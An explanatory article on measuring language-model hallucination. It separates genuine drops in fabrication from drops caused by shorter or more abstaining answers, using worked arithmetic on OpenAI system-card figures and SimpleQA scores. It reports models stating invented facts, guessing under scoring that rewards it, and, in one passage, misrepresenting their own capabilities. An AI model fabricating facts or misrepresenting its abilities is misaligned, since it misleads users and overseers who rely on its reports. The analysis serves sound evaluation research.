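# Distinguishing reduced fabrication from reduced coverage in language model outputs

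## How a hallucination rate can fall when a model says less

Large language models sometimes state invented content as fact, which researchers call fabrication or hallucination. To measure it, they check a model's output against a body of evidence and report the failures as a share of some total, called the hallucination rate. Companies cite this rate when they present a new model as more reliable than the last. The rate falls when a model invents less, but it also tends to fall when a model says less, because an answer with fewer or vaguer statements has fewer chances to be wrong. A lower rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the model invented less or said less.

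*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) includes an answer about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at several levels of caution. For the most cautious version, the model scored its confidence in each statement from 0 to 100, then removed any statement that scored below 98 or replaced it with a vaguer one. A program that searches Wikipedia for support found none for 25.9% of the statements in the full answer and for 5.6% of those in the cautious one.

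Goren and colleagues give only percentages for this example, but 14 unsupported statements out of 54 in the full answer and 2 out of 36 in the cautious answer would produce exactly these figures. If G is the number of grounded claims in an answer and U is the number of ungrounded ones, these counts give G = 40 and U = 14 for the full answer, and G = 34 and U = 2 for the cautious answer.

A *claim* here is one checkable statement of fact. "Albert Einstein was a German-born theoretical physicist" contains two, one about his birthplace and one about his profession. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits text into the smallest such pieces, called atomic facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) uses slightly larger pieces that keep enough context to be checked on their own. Smaller pieces yield more claims from the same text,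 so G and U are comparable between two answers only if both answers are split in the same way.

A claim is *grounded* if the evidence it was checked against supports it, and *ungrounded* if it does not. The evidence may be a supplied document, a set of search results or a reference answer. If G and U are the numbers of grounded and ungrounded claims, the hallucination rate is U/(G + U), which is 14/54 for the full Marburg answer and 2/36 for the cautious one.

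The model learned nothing between the two versions. The cautious answer corrects a mistake by placing all 31 cases in Europe, where the full answer placed only six. But it also omits that part of the outbreak took place in Belgrade and that patient isolation and barrier nursing contained the disease, and it says the monkeys came from Africa without specifying Uganda.

### What it takes to lower the rate

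Suppose an answer contains G grounded claims and U ungrounded ones, and an editing step removes k claims, u of them ungrounded. The hallucination rate changes from U/(G + U) to (U − u)/(G + U − k). The new rate is lower exactly when u/k is greater than U/(G + U), that is, when the share of ungrounded claims is higher among the removed claims than in the original answer.

If an answer makes 50 claims and 10 are ungrounded, its hallucination rate is 20%. Deleting 23 claims, 7 of them ungrounded, leaves 27 claims with 3 ungrounded, a rate of 11.1%. The rate nearly halves, but the answer also loses 16 grounded claims. The deletion is only moderately more selective than a random one, since 30% of the deleted claims were ungrounded, compared with 20% of the whole answer. A model needs only a weak ability to detect its own uncertainty to achieve this reduction.

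Deleting every claim from an answer leaves no ungrounded claims, but the hallucination rate is then 0/0, which is undefined unless a convention assigns it a value. Min and colleagues average only over the prompts a model responds to, so their score excludes refusals. They warn that a model may therefore score higher if it declines too often or states fewer facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead combines precision with the amount of supported content in one score, and sets that score to zero for any answer without a supported fact.

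### Precision, coverage and recall

*Precision* is the share of the claims or answers a model gives that are grounded or correct. For claims, it equals G/(G + U), or one minus the hallucination rate, so higher precision and a lower hallucination rate are the same result. *Coverage* is how much of the correct, relevant information an answer includes out of what it should include. The usual measure is *recall*, the share of the wanted information that the answer gets right.

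Measuring precision takes only the answer and some evidence, but measuring recall requires drawing up a list of what the answer should have contained. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, extract facts from documents retrieved for the question and have a language model rate each fact for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. Recall is then the share of listed facts that the answer covers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* uses a method that takes less work, which is to fix a number K of supported facts that a reader would want and measure the answer against that number. This rewards an answer for having enough supported facts, whether or not they are the right ones.

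G alone is a poor stand-in for coverage. Frankfurt had cases in 1967 too, and neither Marburg answer mentions it. No count of the claims in those answers could bring that omission to light, because the missing fact is in neither of them. Vagueness escapes the count as well. The full answer gave a fatality rate of at least 20% and the cautious one a "double-digit" rate, and each statement counts as one claim. On the counts above G fell by only 15%, from 40 to 34. Goren and colleagues also estimate how much information each version carries, giving vague claims less weight, and on that measure the cautious answer kept 47% of the original. (Some of the missing 53% was wrong and no loss to anyone, since their measure weighs claims by how specific they are and not by whether they are true.)

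In tests made of short questions, *abstention* means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. The *answer rate* is the share of questions that a model attempts, whether or not it gets them right. Researchers who study selective prediction, in which a system may decline to give an output, call this share "coverage". It differs from coverage of content, because a model can attempt every question and get none of them right.

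A hypothetical model answers 100 questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Its developers then make it more cautious, and it abstains on 30 of them, 25 that it used to get wrong and 5 that it used to get right. It now answers 70% of the questions, getting 55 right and 15 wrong. Its hallucination rate has fallen from 40% to 15% if measured over all questions, but only to 21% if measured over the questions it answered. Both figures are correct, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows its denominator.

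Recall in such a test is the share of questions the model gets right out of those it could answer, here 55 out of 60, or 92%. The 60 is known only because this example is invented. When a model abstains in a real test, we can't tell whether it knew the answer. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) defines recall using a hypothetical oracle that can tell whether the model knows the answer to each question, then notes that the problem disappears when comparing methods built on the same underlying model.

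### Ungrounded does not mean false

Fabrication is stating invented content as fact. Evaluators can't count inventions directly, so they count ungrounded claims or wrong answers instead, which can overestimate or underestimate fabrication.

Some ungrounded claims are true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two relations that a single label often covers. A reference may contradict a claim, or it may merely fail to support it, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose the question is which solo album George Harrison released first, and the reference answer is just the title, "Wonderwall Music". A model gives the title and adds that the album came out in November 1968. The date is correct but absent from the reference, so a checker that requires support for everything will mark the answer as a hallucination, while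 a checker that looks for contradictions and untrue details will pass it.

Whether a claim counts as supported can depend on which page the checker reads. In the biographies that Min and colleagues examined, annotators marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul* as unsupported. Wikipedia's page on Arbore does not mention this, but its page on *Românul* does. Even a claim that contradicts the evidence may be true, if the evidence is wrong. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that says "water is odorless" is correct but ungrounded.

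A grounded claim can repeat an error in its source. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test a sentence s against a source P by asking whether a reader would accept "According to P, s". They deliberately avoid judging whether s is true, and leave the quality of the source to a separate check. A false claim can therefore pass the test. For example, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota contest he had made up. Within a day ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Their claim was grounded in his page, but it was false because Germain had invented it. Citing the page would not have fixed the error,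 since a wrong answer can correctly cite a document that contains false information (*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, 2024).

So U counts both inventions and true claims that the evidence happens to lack, and it misses errors that also appear in the evidence. The Wikipedia program in the Marburg example uses one label for claims it can refute and claims it finds no evidence about. Jafari and colleagues separate the two, and in their tests unsupported claims outnumbered contradicted ones for every model and every set of prompts, so the mixing matters. U can therefore fall because a model has stopped stating true but obscure things that the evidence does not record, which looks the same as a drop in fabrication. Checking both versions of the model against the same evidence helps, but not if the newer one has shifted towards the facts that this evidence covers best.

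### Reading the two counts together

Subject to these reservations, readers can learn a good deal from G and U together that they can't learn from the rate alone. The table starts from the answer described earlier, which has 40 grounded claims, 10 ungrounded claims and a rate of 20%.

| Change in the counts | New G | New U | New rate | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U falls and G holds | 40 | 5 | 11.1% | Less fabrication |
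| U and G fall in proportion | 20 | 5 | 20% | Less said, at the same precision |
| U falls faster than G | 24 | 3 | 11.1% | A mixture of the two |
| U holds and G rises | 80 | 10 | 11.1% | The rate falls although nothing false has gone |

Three of these changes lead to the same hallucination rate even though they are very different. Any of the three could be reported in a press release as cutting hallucinations by nearly half.

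When a model shortens its answers and its ungrounded claims fall in proportion to its total claims, the hallucination rate per claim stays the same, but the rate per answer falls. If both counts halve, for example, a model that made 10 ungrounded claims per answer now makes 5, with no gain in precision.

A combination of higher precision and fewer claims is the hardest pattern to interpret. It is equally consistent with a model that drops its doubtful claims but is otherwise unchanged and with one that has become more accurate on some subjects and briefer on others. One can calculate how much of the fall in the hallucination rate comes from precision and how much from volume, but that doesn't show what changed inside the model.

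A rise in G with U unchanged may be real progress, since the reader gets twice as many supported facts and no more unsupported ones. The extra claims may also be padding. *Core* (2024) gives the extreme case, a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets perfect precision. Even a steady G is reassuring only if the 40 claims are about as useful as the 40 they replaced. Still, reporting the counts takes almost no effort. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), for instance, lists the number of claims beside the unsupported share to rule out the explanation that its models had lower error rates because they made fewer claims.

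### When leaving a claim out is the right choice

Reduced coverage is not in itself a fault. Suppose a claim has probability p of being right, and that it benefits the reader by b if right and harms the reader by c if wrong. Stating it helps on average if p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently if p > c/(b + c). If a wrong claim does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should state only claims that are more than 80% likely to be right. A model that used to state everything above 50% and now uses this threshold will omit some true claims, but its readers will be better off. Moving the threshold traces a curve of error rate against answer rate, along which the model's caution changes but its knowledge stays the same.

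How much a model may omit depends on the task. He et al. give a model a list of claims to use in either a rewriting task or a summary. In the rewriting task, the model must use every claim, so each omission is an error. In the summary, it may choose the relevant claims, and omissions are not penalized. The model may not add claims in either task.

It also matters whether the reader can see that something is missing. A model that omits Belgrade without comment leaves the reader to suppose that the outbreak was confined to Marburg, whereas one that says it is unsure whether the outbreak reached other cities tells the reader where to look further. OpenAI's published guidance for its models leans towards disclosure, since it treats being truthful about uncertainty as part of honesty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Both omissions produce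 the same counts, though, because each output has one fewer claim about Belgrade and no ungrounded claim in its place.

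## OpenAI's counts of correct and incorrect claims in ChatGPT answers

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test on everyday ChatGPT questions and gives enough data to calculate the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer.

OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering, with its predecessor o3, and the faster gpt-5-main with its predecessor GPT-4o. All four models received prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and could browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them for minor and major errors.

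OpenAI reports three measures. The claim-level hallucination rate is the percentage of factual claims that contain a minor or major error. The response-level rate is the percentage of responses with at least one major error. The third measure is the average number of correct claims per response. OpenAI discusses only the two rates in the text of the card, but the accompanying chart shows an average of 7.2 correct claims for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3. The columns marked "inferred" in the table below are calculated from the chart's figures, as the next part explains.

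| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | All claims per response (inferred) | Incorrect claims per response (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.82 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.81 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.53 | 0.63 |

The share of claims that are incorrect is 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for its predecessor, and 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for its predecessor. Both GPT-5 models also make fewer correct claims per response, so some of the improvement may come from saying less.

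The reliability of these figures depends on the grader. OpenAI had people judge the extracted claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Still, 25% disagreement is high when the error rates run from 4.5% to 12.9%. If the grader flags at most 13% of claims and people flag fewer, they can disagree on a quarter of all claims only if they almost never flag the same one. The claims in this check therefore probably included a higher share of suspected errors than ordinary answers do, so the 75% agreement is weak evidence of the grader's accuracy on the full test.

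The models can still be compared fairly if the grader is equally strict with all of them. The effect of vagueness is harder to rule out, because the grader presumably marks statements as correct when they are too vague to refute, like the "double-digit" fatality rate in the Marburg answer. The grader may also miss or merge claims when it extracts them, which would distort both the number of claims and the rate.

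### Working out the incorrect claims per response

Let N be the average number of claims per response, e the share of claims that are incorrect, and W the average number of incorrect claims per response, so W = N × e. OpenAI reports e and the average number of correct claims per response, which equals N × (1 − e), so dividing that number by 1 − e gives N. For o3, which averaged 7.7 correct claims per response and had an e of 0.127, N = 7.7/0.873 = 8.82 and W = 8.82 × 0.127 = 1.12.

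This inference holds only if OpenAI pooled the claims, dividing all the incorrect claims in the test by all the claims. OpenAI's definition of the rate as a percentage of factual claims fits that reading. If OpenAI instead averaged the error rates of individual responses, the formula could give the wrong answer. Suppose a test has two responses, one consisting of a single wrong claim and the other of nine correct ones. There are 4.5 correct claims per response, the pooled error rate is 10%, and the average of the two responses' error rates is 50%. The formula gives the correct answer of 0.5 incorrect claims per response from the pooled rate, but 4.5 from the averaged rate.

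On the pooled reading, the number of incorrect claims per response (W) falls by about 0.78 from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, and the number of correct claims falls by 0.5. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, W falls by about 0.38 and the number of correct claims by 0.9. The total falls by about 1.28 claims per response in both cases, but gpt-5-thinking makes about 0.6 fewer correct claims for each incorrect claim eliminated, while gpt-5-main makes about 2.4 fewer.

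If the lost claims were of average usefulness, gpt-5-main's readers gained from the trade only if a wrong claim does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. That is easy to believe for medical advice but less so for film recommendations. gpt-5-thinking's readers gained even if a wrong claim does somewhat less harm than a right one does good.

### How much of the fall came from saying less

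Incorrect claims per response can fall because there are fewer claims or because a smaller share of them is wrong. An exact formula separates the two:

change in W = (mean e × change in N) + (mean N × change in e)

Here "mean" is the average of the old and new models' values. The product in the first bracket is the volume part, the fall we would expect if the model had simply made fewer claims at a typical error rate. The product in the second bracket is the precision part.

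From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the number of incorrect claims per answer falls by 0.78. The volume part is about 0.11, which is the two models' mean error rate (8.6%) multiplied by the fall in N (1.28). The precision part is about 0.67, which is their mean number of claims (8.18) multiplied by the fall in the error rate (8.2 percentage points). Making fewer claims therefore accounts for 14% of the fall in incorrect claims.

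From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, N again falls by 1.28 and the mean error rate is 11.25%, so the volume part is about 0.14. The precision part is 7.17 × 3.3 percentage points, or about 0.24. Saying less accounts for about 38% of the total fall of 0.38, a much larger share than for gpt-5-thinking.

Using the mean error rate is a convention, and other choices change the split. If we apply the old model's error rate to the missing claims, the volume share rises to 21% for gpt-5-thinking and 43% for gpt-5-main. With the new model's error rate, the shares are 7% and 32%. The ranges don't overlap, so brevity accounts for more of gpt-5-main's improvement than of gpt-5-thinking's whichever rate we use.

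The precision part may not all come from improved knowledge, because the formula also includes in it any benefit from dropping doubtful claims instead of random ones. Deletion alone could turn GPT-4o's average answer into gpt-5-main's if 30% of the deleted claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims overall. That would require only a fairly weak ability to identify doubtful claims. Turning o3's average answer into gpt-5-thinking's the same way would require 61% of the deleted claims to be wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's claims overall. Such a filter would remove 70% of o3's errors and only 6% of its correct claims.

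Deletion alone could thus plausibly explain gpt-5-main's results, but it is a strained explanation for those of gpt-5-thinking, which probably gets right many things that o3 got wrong. OpenAI says it trained the GPT-5 models to browse more effectively, and better searching would replace wrong claims with right ones instead of removing them. The counts are net figures, so they are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. If a model dropped five claims and added four others, the averages would show only a loss of one.

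The counts also don't measure how much coverage the new models lost, because OpenAI had no list of what each answer should have contained. The half a correct claim missing from gpt-5-thinking's average response might be an important warning or an unnecessary remark.

The response-level rate, which counts only major errors, fell further than the number of incorrect claims did, by 78% against 70% for gpt-5-thinking and by 44% against 38% for gpt-5-main. Major errors probably fell faster than minor ones. They may also have become more concentrated in a few answers.

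OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking and o3 on public prompts that ask for long answers, taken from the benchmarks LongFact and FActScore. As the grader, o3 listed the factual claims relevant to each prompt. Separate copies of o3 then used a browser to check the claims in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, both with and without browsing. But this compares errors per claim, so without a count of claims, readers can't tell how much of the difference came from making fewer claims and how much from making more accurate ones.

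The counts from the production test also cannot be compared with those in later cards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) accompanied GPT-5.2 that December. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI now reported errors in 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims and major errors in 7.3% of its responses, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in August. A change in the test is more likely than a change in the model to explain why the first rate fell by about three quarters while the second rose by about half. If the grader had begun to split answers into smaller claims, for example, the error rate per claim could fall without any response becoming more accurate.

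### GPT-5.5 made more claims

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are especially likely to produce hallucinations, so they don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

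The arithmetic supports this explanation. If each claim has a chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, then all n claims in a response are right with probability (1 − e)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^n. This chance is 26% for ten claims with an error rate of 3%, and also for thirteen claims with an error rate of 2.3%. The error rate per claim is 23% lower in the second case, but a reader is just as likely to receive a response that contains an error.

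These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI's text doesn't state how many claims either model made. They are based on reading "23% more likely to be correct" as a 23% lower error rate. Read literally, the phrase would mean that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, which is possible only if more than 18% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong. GPT-5.4 could have been wrong that often on prompts this difficult, but a lower error rate seems the more natural meaning. Under that reading, the formula implies that GPT-5.5 made roughly 20% to 26% more claims per response, depending on how often GPT-5.4 was wrong.

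On average, the ten-claim answer contains 9.7 correct claims and 0.30 incorrect ones, and the thirteen-claim answer contains 12.7 correct and 0.30 incorrect. In the split used above, the volume part adds about 0.08 incorrect claims and the precision part removes about the same number. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate would then have fallen because grounded claims rose while ungrounded ones held steady.

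The lower error rate per claim helps a reader who looks up one fact in the answer, but it hardly helps someone who pastes the whole answer into a report, because one error is enough to spoil it. The longer answer is an improvement only if the three extra claims are useful.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are. A model that confuses two people with the same name will make several wrong claims in one response and none in the next. At the same overall error rate, this clustering leaves more responses free of errors than the formula predicts. Two models that make the same number of claims with the same precision can therefore have different shares of error-free responses because their errors cluster differently.

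OpenAI also checked for several kinds of deceptive behaviour on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, and the results in the same card suggest that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms, which may have affected the two models differently, and it planned to investigate further. Until that is resolved, the improvement on user-flagged conversations can't be taken as evidence that GPT-5.5 fabricates less in general.

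### "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims"

In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), announced "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

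OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind these numbers. OpenAI used three sets of prompts. One represents ChatGPT conversations heavy in factual content, another comes from conversations users had flagged, and the last contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI chose hard prompts for all three sets and warns that the error rates don't reflect how often ChatGPT hallucinates in everyday use. A language model with web access graded the answers.

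OpenAI names two measures for each set, the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one such error. It doesn't include the number of claims per response, so "52.5% fewer" could refer to either the rate of incorrect claims or their number. The difference matters if the length of the answers changed.

If GPT-5.3 Instant made ten claims per response and one was wrong, a 52.5% cut would lower its error rate from 10% to 4.75%. A new model with that lower rate that also made ten claims would average 9.5 correct claims and 0.48 incorrect ones per response. If it made only seven, it would average 6.7 correct and 0.33 incorrect. OpenAI could report the same percentage reduction in both cases, although the shorter response would contain about a quarter fewer correct claims than GPT-5.3 Instant's nine.

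If the percentage instead refers to the number of incorrect claims, it would overstate the gain in precision when answers get shorter. With seven claims per response, 52.5% fewer incorrect claims would leave 0.475 per response, or 6.8% of claims. The share of claims that are incorrect would have fallen by only about a third.

Even without a claim count, we can infer that the number of incorrect claims per response almost certainly fell. If OpenAI meant the rate of incorrect claims, the new model would have to make more than twice as many claims per response as the old one to produce as many incorrect ones, and such a large increase is unlikely. It is less clear how the number of correct claims changed. OpenAI describes the new model's responses as "tighter and more to-the-point without losing substance", which suggests shorter answers.

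OpenAI's own health results suggest that shorter answers don't explain the medical part of the improvement. HealthBench scores answers to health questions against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. The average response on this test grew from 1,724 characters with GPT-5.3 Instant to 1,922 with GPT-5.5 Instant. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' use of the model, it grew from 2,285 to 2,775. The scores also rose, with and without OpenAI's adjustment for length. This evidence is indirect, because character counts don't measure the number of claims and these are not the high-stakes prompts, and it doesn't apply to the legal and financial parts of the improvement.

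### What OpenAI reports for GPT-6

The most prominent hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day, then changed them back. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's on the original figures and nearly five times on the temporary ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test setup. That variation is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about this benchmark and omits even the number of test items.

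The benchmark probably doesn't measure errors about the world. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it in a table of alignment results and reports in the text on alignment that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The benchmark figures have about the same ratio, 12.2% to 4.2%. If these are the same test, the 4.2% concerns statements about what the model can do, such as whether it has access to a tool. A model could improve greatly on such a test and still invent as many dates and quotations as before.

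A separate test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures errors about the world, again using conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI checked whether each response contained any factual error and whether it repeated the specific error the user had reported. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both metrics, most clearly at settings that leave it very little time to reason. The test does not measure the error rate per claim or the number of claims.

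Saying less can improve the second metric as well as the first, because a model that leaves a subject out can't repeat a reported error about it. If a user had flagged a wrong date of birth, for example, a new answer with the right date and a new answer with no date would both pass. Reporting correct claims per response, as OpenAI had done earlier, would have helped to distinguish the two.

Astra's average HealthBench response had 1,760 characters, against 1,764 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra scored higher. On HealthBench Professional, its responses were about 1% shorter than Sol's and again scored higher. Unless Astra behaves very differently on the flagged conversations, shorter answers are unlikely to explain much of its improvement.

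The results differ for two cheaper models that OpenAI added to the card later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI reports that they make substantially fewer factual errors than their GPT-5.6 counterparts on the flagged conversations, and that their HealthBench answers are about 45% and 35% shorter. The unadjusted HealthBench score fell from 55.6 to 47.1 for Sol and from 55.4 to 50.0 for Luna. OpenAI attributes the weaker results to "lower coverage" of the details in the rubrics.

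Making 45% fewer claims could lower the response-level error rate considerably without any gain in precision. Suppose that half of the older Sol's responses contained an error, and that GPT-6 Sol made 45% fewer claims with the same error rate per claim. If errors are independent, the response-level rate would fall to about 32%, a relative fall of 37%. If 80% of the older model's responses had contained an error, the rate would fall to 59%. The cuts in the flagged conversations may not have been as deep as those in the health questions, and GPT-6 Sol may well be more precise too, but a fall of this size in its response-level rate would not be evidence of either.

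Whether the shorter answers are worse depends partly on how heavily the score penalizes length. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Sol's answers averaged 1,573 characters, about half its predecessor's 3,228. It scored 59.5 before any adjustment for length, against 64.1 for its predecessor. OpenAI's adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate below that length. After the adjustment, GPT-6 Sol scores 60.8 and its predecessor 60.5.

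## SimpleQA: what happens when a model may decline to answer

Declined questions are easy to count when a test consists of short questions with one answer each. A model gets each question right, gets it wrong or declines it, and the three shares add up to 100%. Graders don't need a list of what a complete answer would contain, which OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations lacked.

The standard test of this kind is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 questions, each of which must have a single answer that doesn't change over time. For example, one question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two answers matched. The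 question's writer also had to show that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore harder than everyday use, and its error rates don't apply there. After a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the test is faulty.

A language model grades each response against the reference answer. A response is correct if it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. A response that neither contains nor contradicts the reference answer counts as not attempted. Vague responses usually fall into this last group, so a model can't earn credit by giving a vague answer when it doesn't know the exact number. For example, when the reference answer is 120,000, "more than 50k" counts as not attempted.

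### The F-score

Let c, i and n be the numbers of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and not attempted. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions answered correctly, c/(c + i + n), which is similar to recall but also counts questions the model had no chance of getting right. They also report the share of attempted questions answered correctly, c/(c + i), which is precision. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2c/(2c + 2i + n).

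Models with similar F-scores can have very different rates of wrong answers. A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets 19% of all questions right and is right on 80% of its attempts has about the same F-score. The first model gives a wrong answer to 70% of the questions and the second to about 5%.

The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a model always gains by giving an answer it is more than 50% sure of, but the actual threshold is lower. Suppose a model has answered c questions correctly and i incorrectly, has declined n, and has one left. If it declines the last question, its F-score is 2c/D, where D = 2c + 2i + n + 1. If it answers with probability p of being right, its expected F-score is 2(c + p)/(D + 1). Answering gives the higher expected score exactly when p > c/D, which is half the F-score it would get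 by declining. A model with an F-score of 30% should therefore answer whenever it is more than 15% sure, even though up to 85% of such answers could be wrong.

### Two points of right answers for 49 points of wrong ones

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing facts partly because most tests reward guessing. OpenAI's accompanying blog post of the same name (2025) illustrates the argument with SimpleQA results for two small reasoning models. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%.

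The newer model's rate of correct answers was two points lower than o4-mini's, and its rate of wrong answers was 49 points lower. Its users are better off if a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would still rank o4-mini above it.

The hallucination rate falls from 75% to 26% of all questions, but only from 76% to 54% of those attempted. If we split the 49-point drop as we did for the ChatGPT answers, about 33 points come from attempting fewer questions and 16 from greater precision on those attempted. Again, the greater precision needn't reflect new knowledge.

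A later experiment largely settles the matter. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested both models again, calling the newer one GPT-5-mini. They asked each question on its own, then again with an instruction to make a best guess if unsure.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
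| 2025 figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 2025 figures | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| 2026 rerun, plain question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| 2026 rerun, plain question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| 2026 rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| 2026 rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models have to guess, they do almost equally badly. GPT-5-mini fabricates less on the plain questions, in the sense that fewer false statements reach the user, but almost all of this advantage comes from its willingness to decline rather than from its slightly greater knowledge.

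The rerun also gives a better estimate of how many right answers GPT-5-mini lost by declining. Guessing raised its share of right answers by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, so by declining it lost about one right answer for every ten wrong ones it avoided. The comparison with o4-mini had suggested one for every 24, which understated the loss because o4-mini has slightly less factual knowledge. Still, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave without being told to guess.

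### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. If a model would be right with probability p, answering scores p points on average and declining scores zero, so answering gives the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over a thousand such questions, a model that guesses will get about three right and 997 wrong, and will outrank a model that declines them all.

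Kalai and colleagues prove the general case, in which the model may have any beliefs about the answer key. Under every possible key, some response other than an abstention earns the point. Because there are finitely many plausible responses, at least one has a positive chance of earning it, while an abstention has none.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten prominent benchmarks score abstentions. The benchmarks come from two general leaderboards, plus the software test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. Nine use right-or-wrong scoring and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations, so even there a model may score lower for honestly abstaining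 than for making up an answer.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. In the *Nature* article, they acknowledge that one of the leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection in which some tests do accept "I don't know". The survey is good evidence about the scores that developers advertised in mid-2025, but weaker evidence that those scores cause hallucinations, because it doesn't show how developers respond to them. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so the company evidently considers more than accuracy on one test when deciding what to release.

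### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The earlier rule for stating a doubtful claim applies here, with a benefit of 1 and a harm of L, so a model should answer only when its probability p of being right is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for L:

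L = t/(1 − t)

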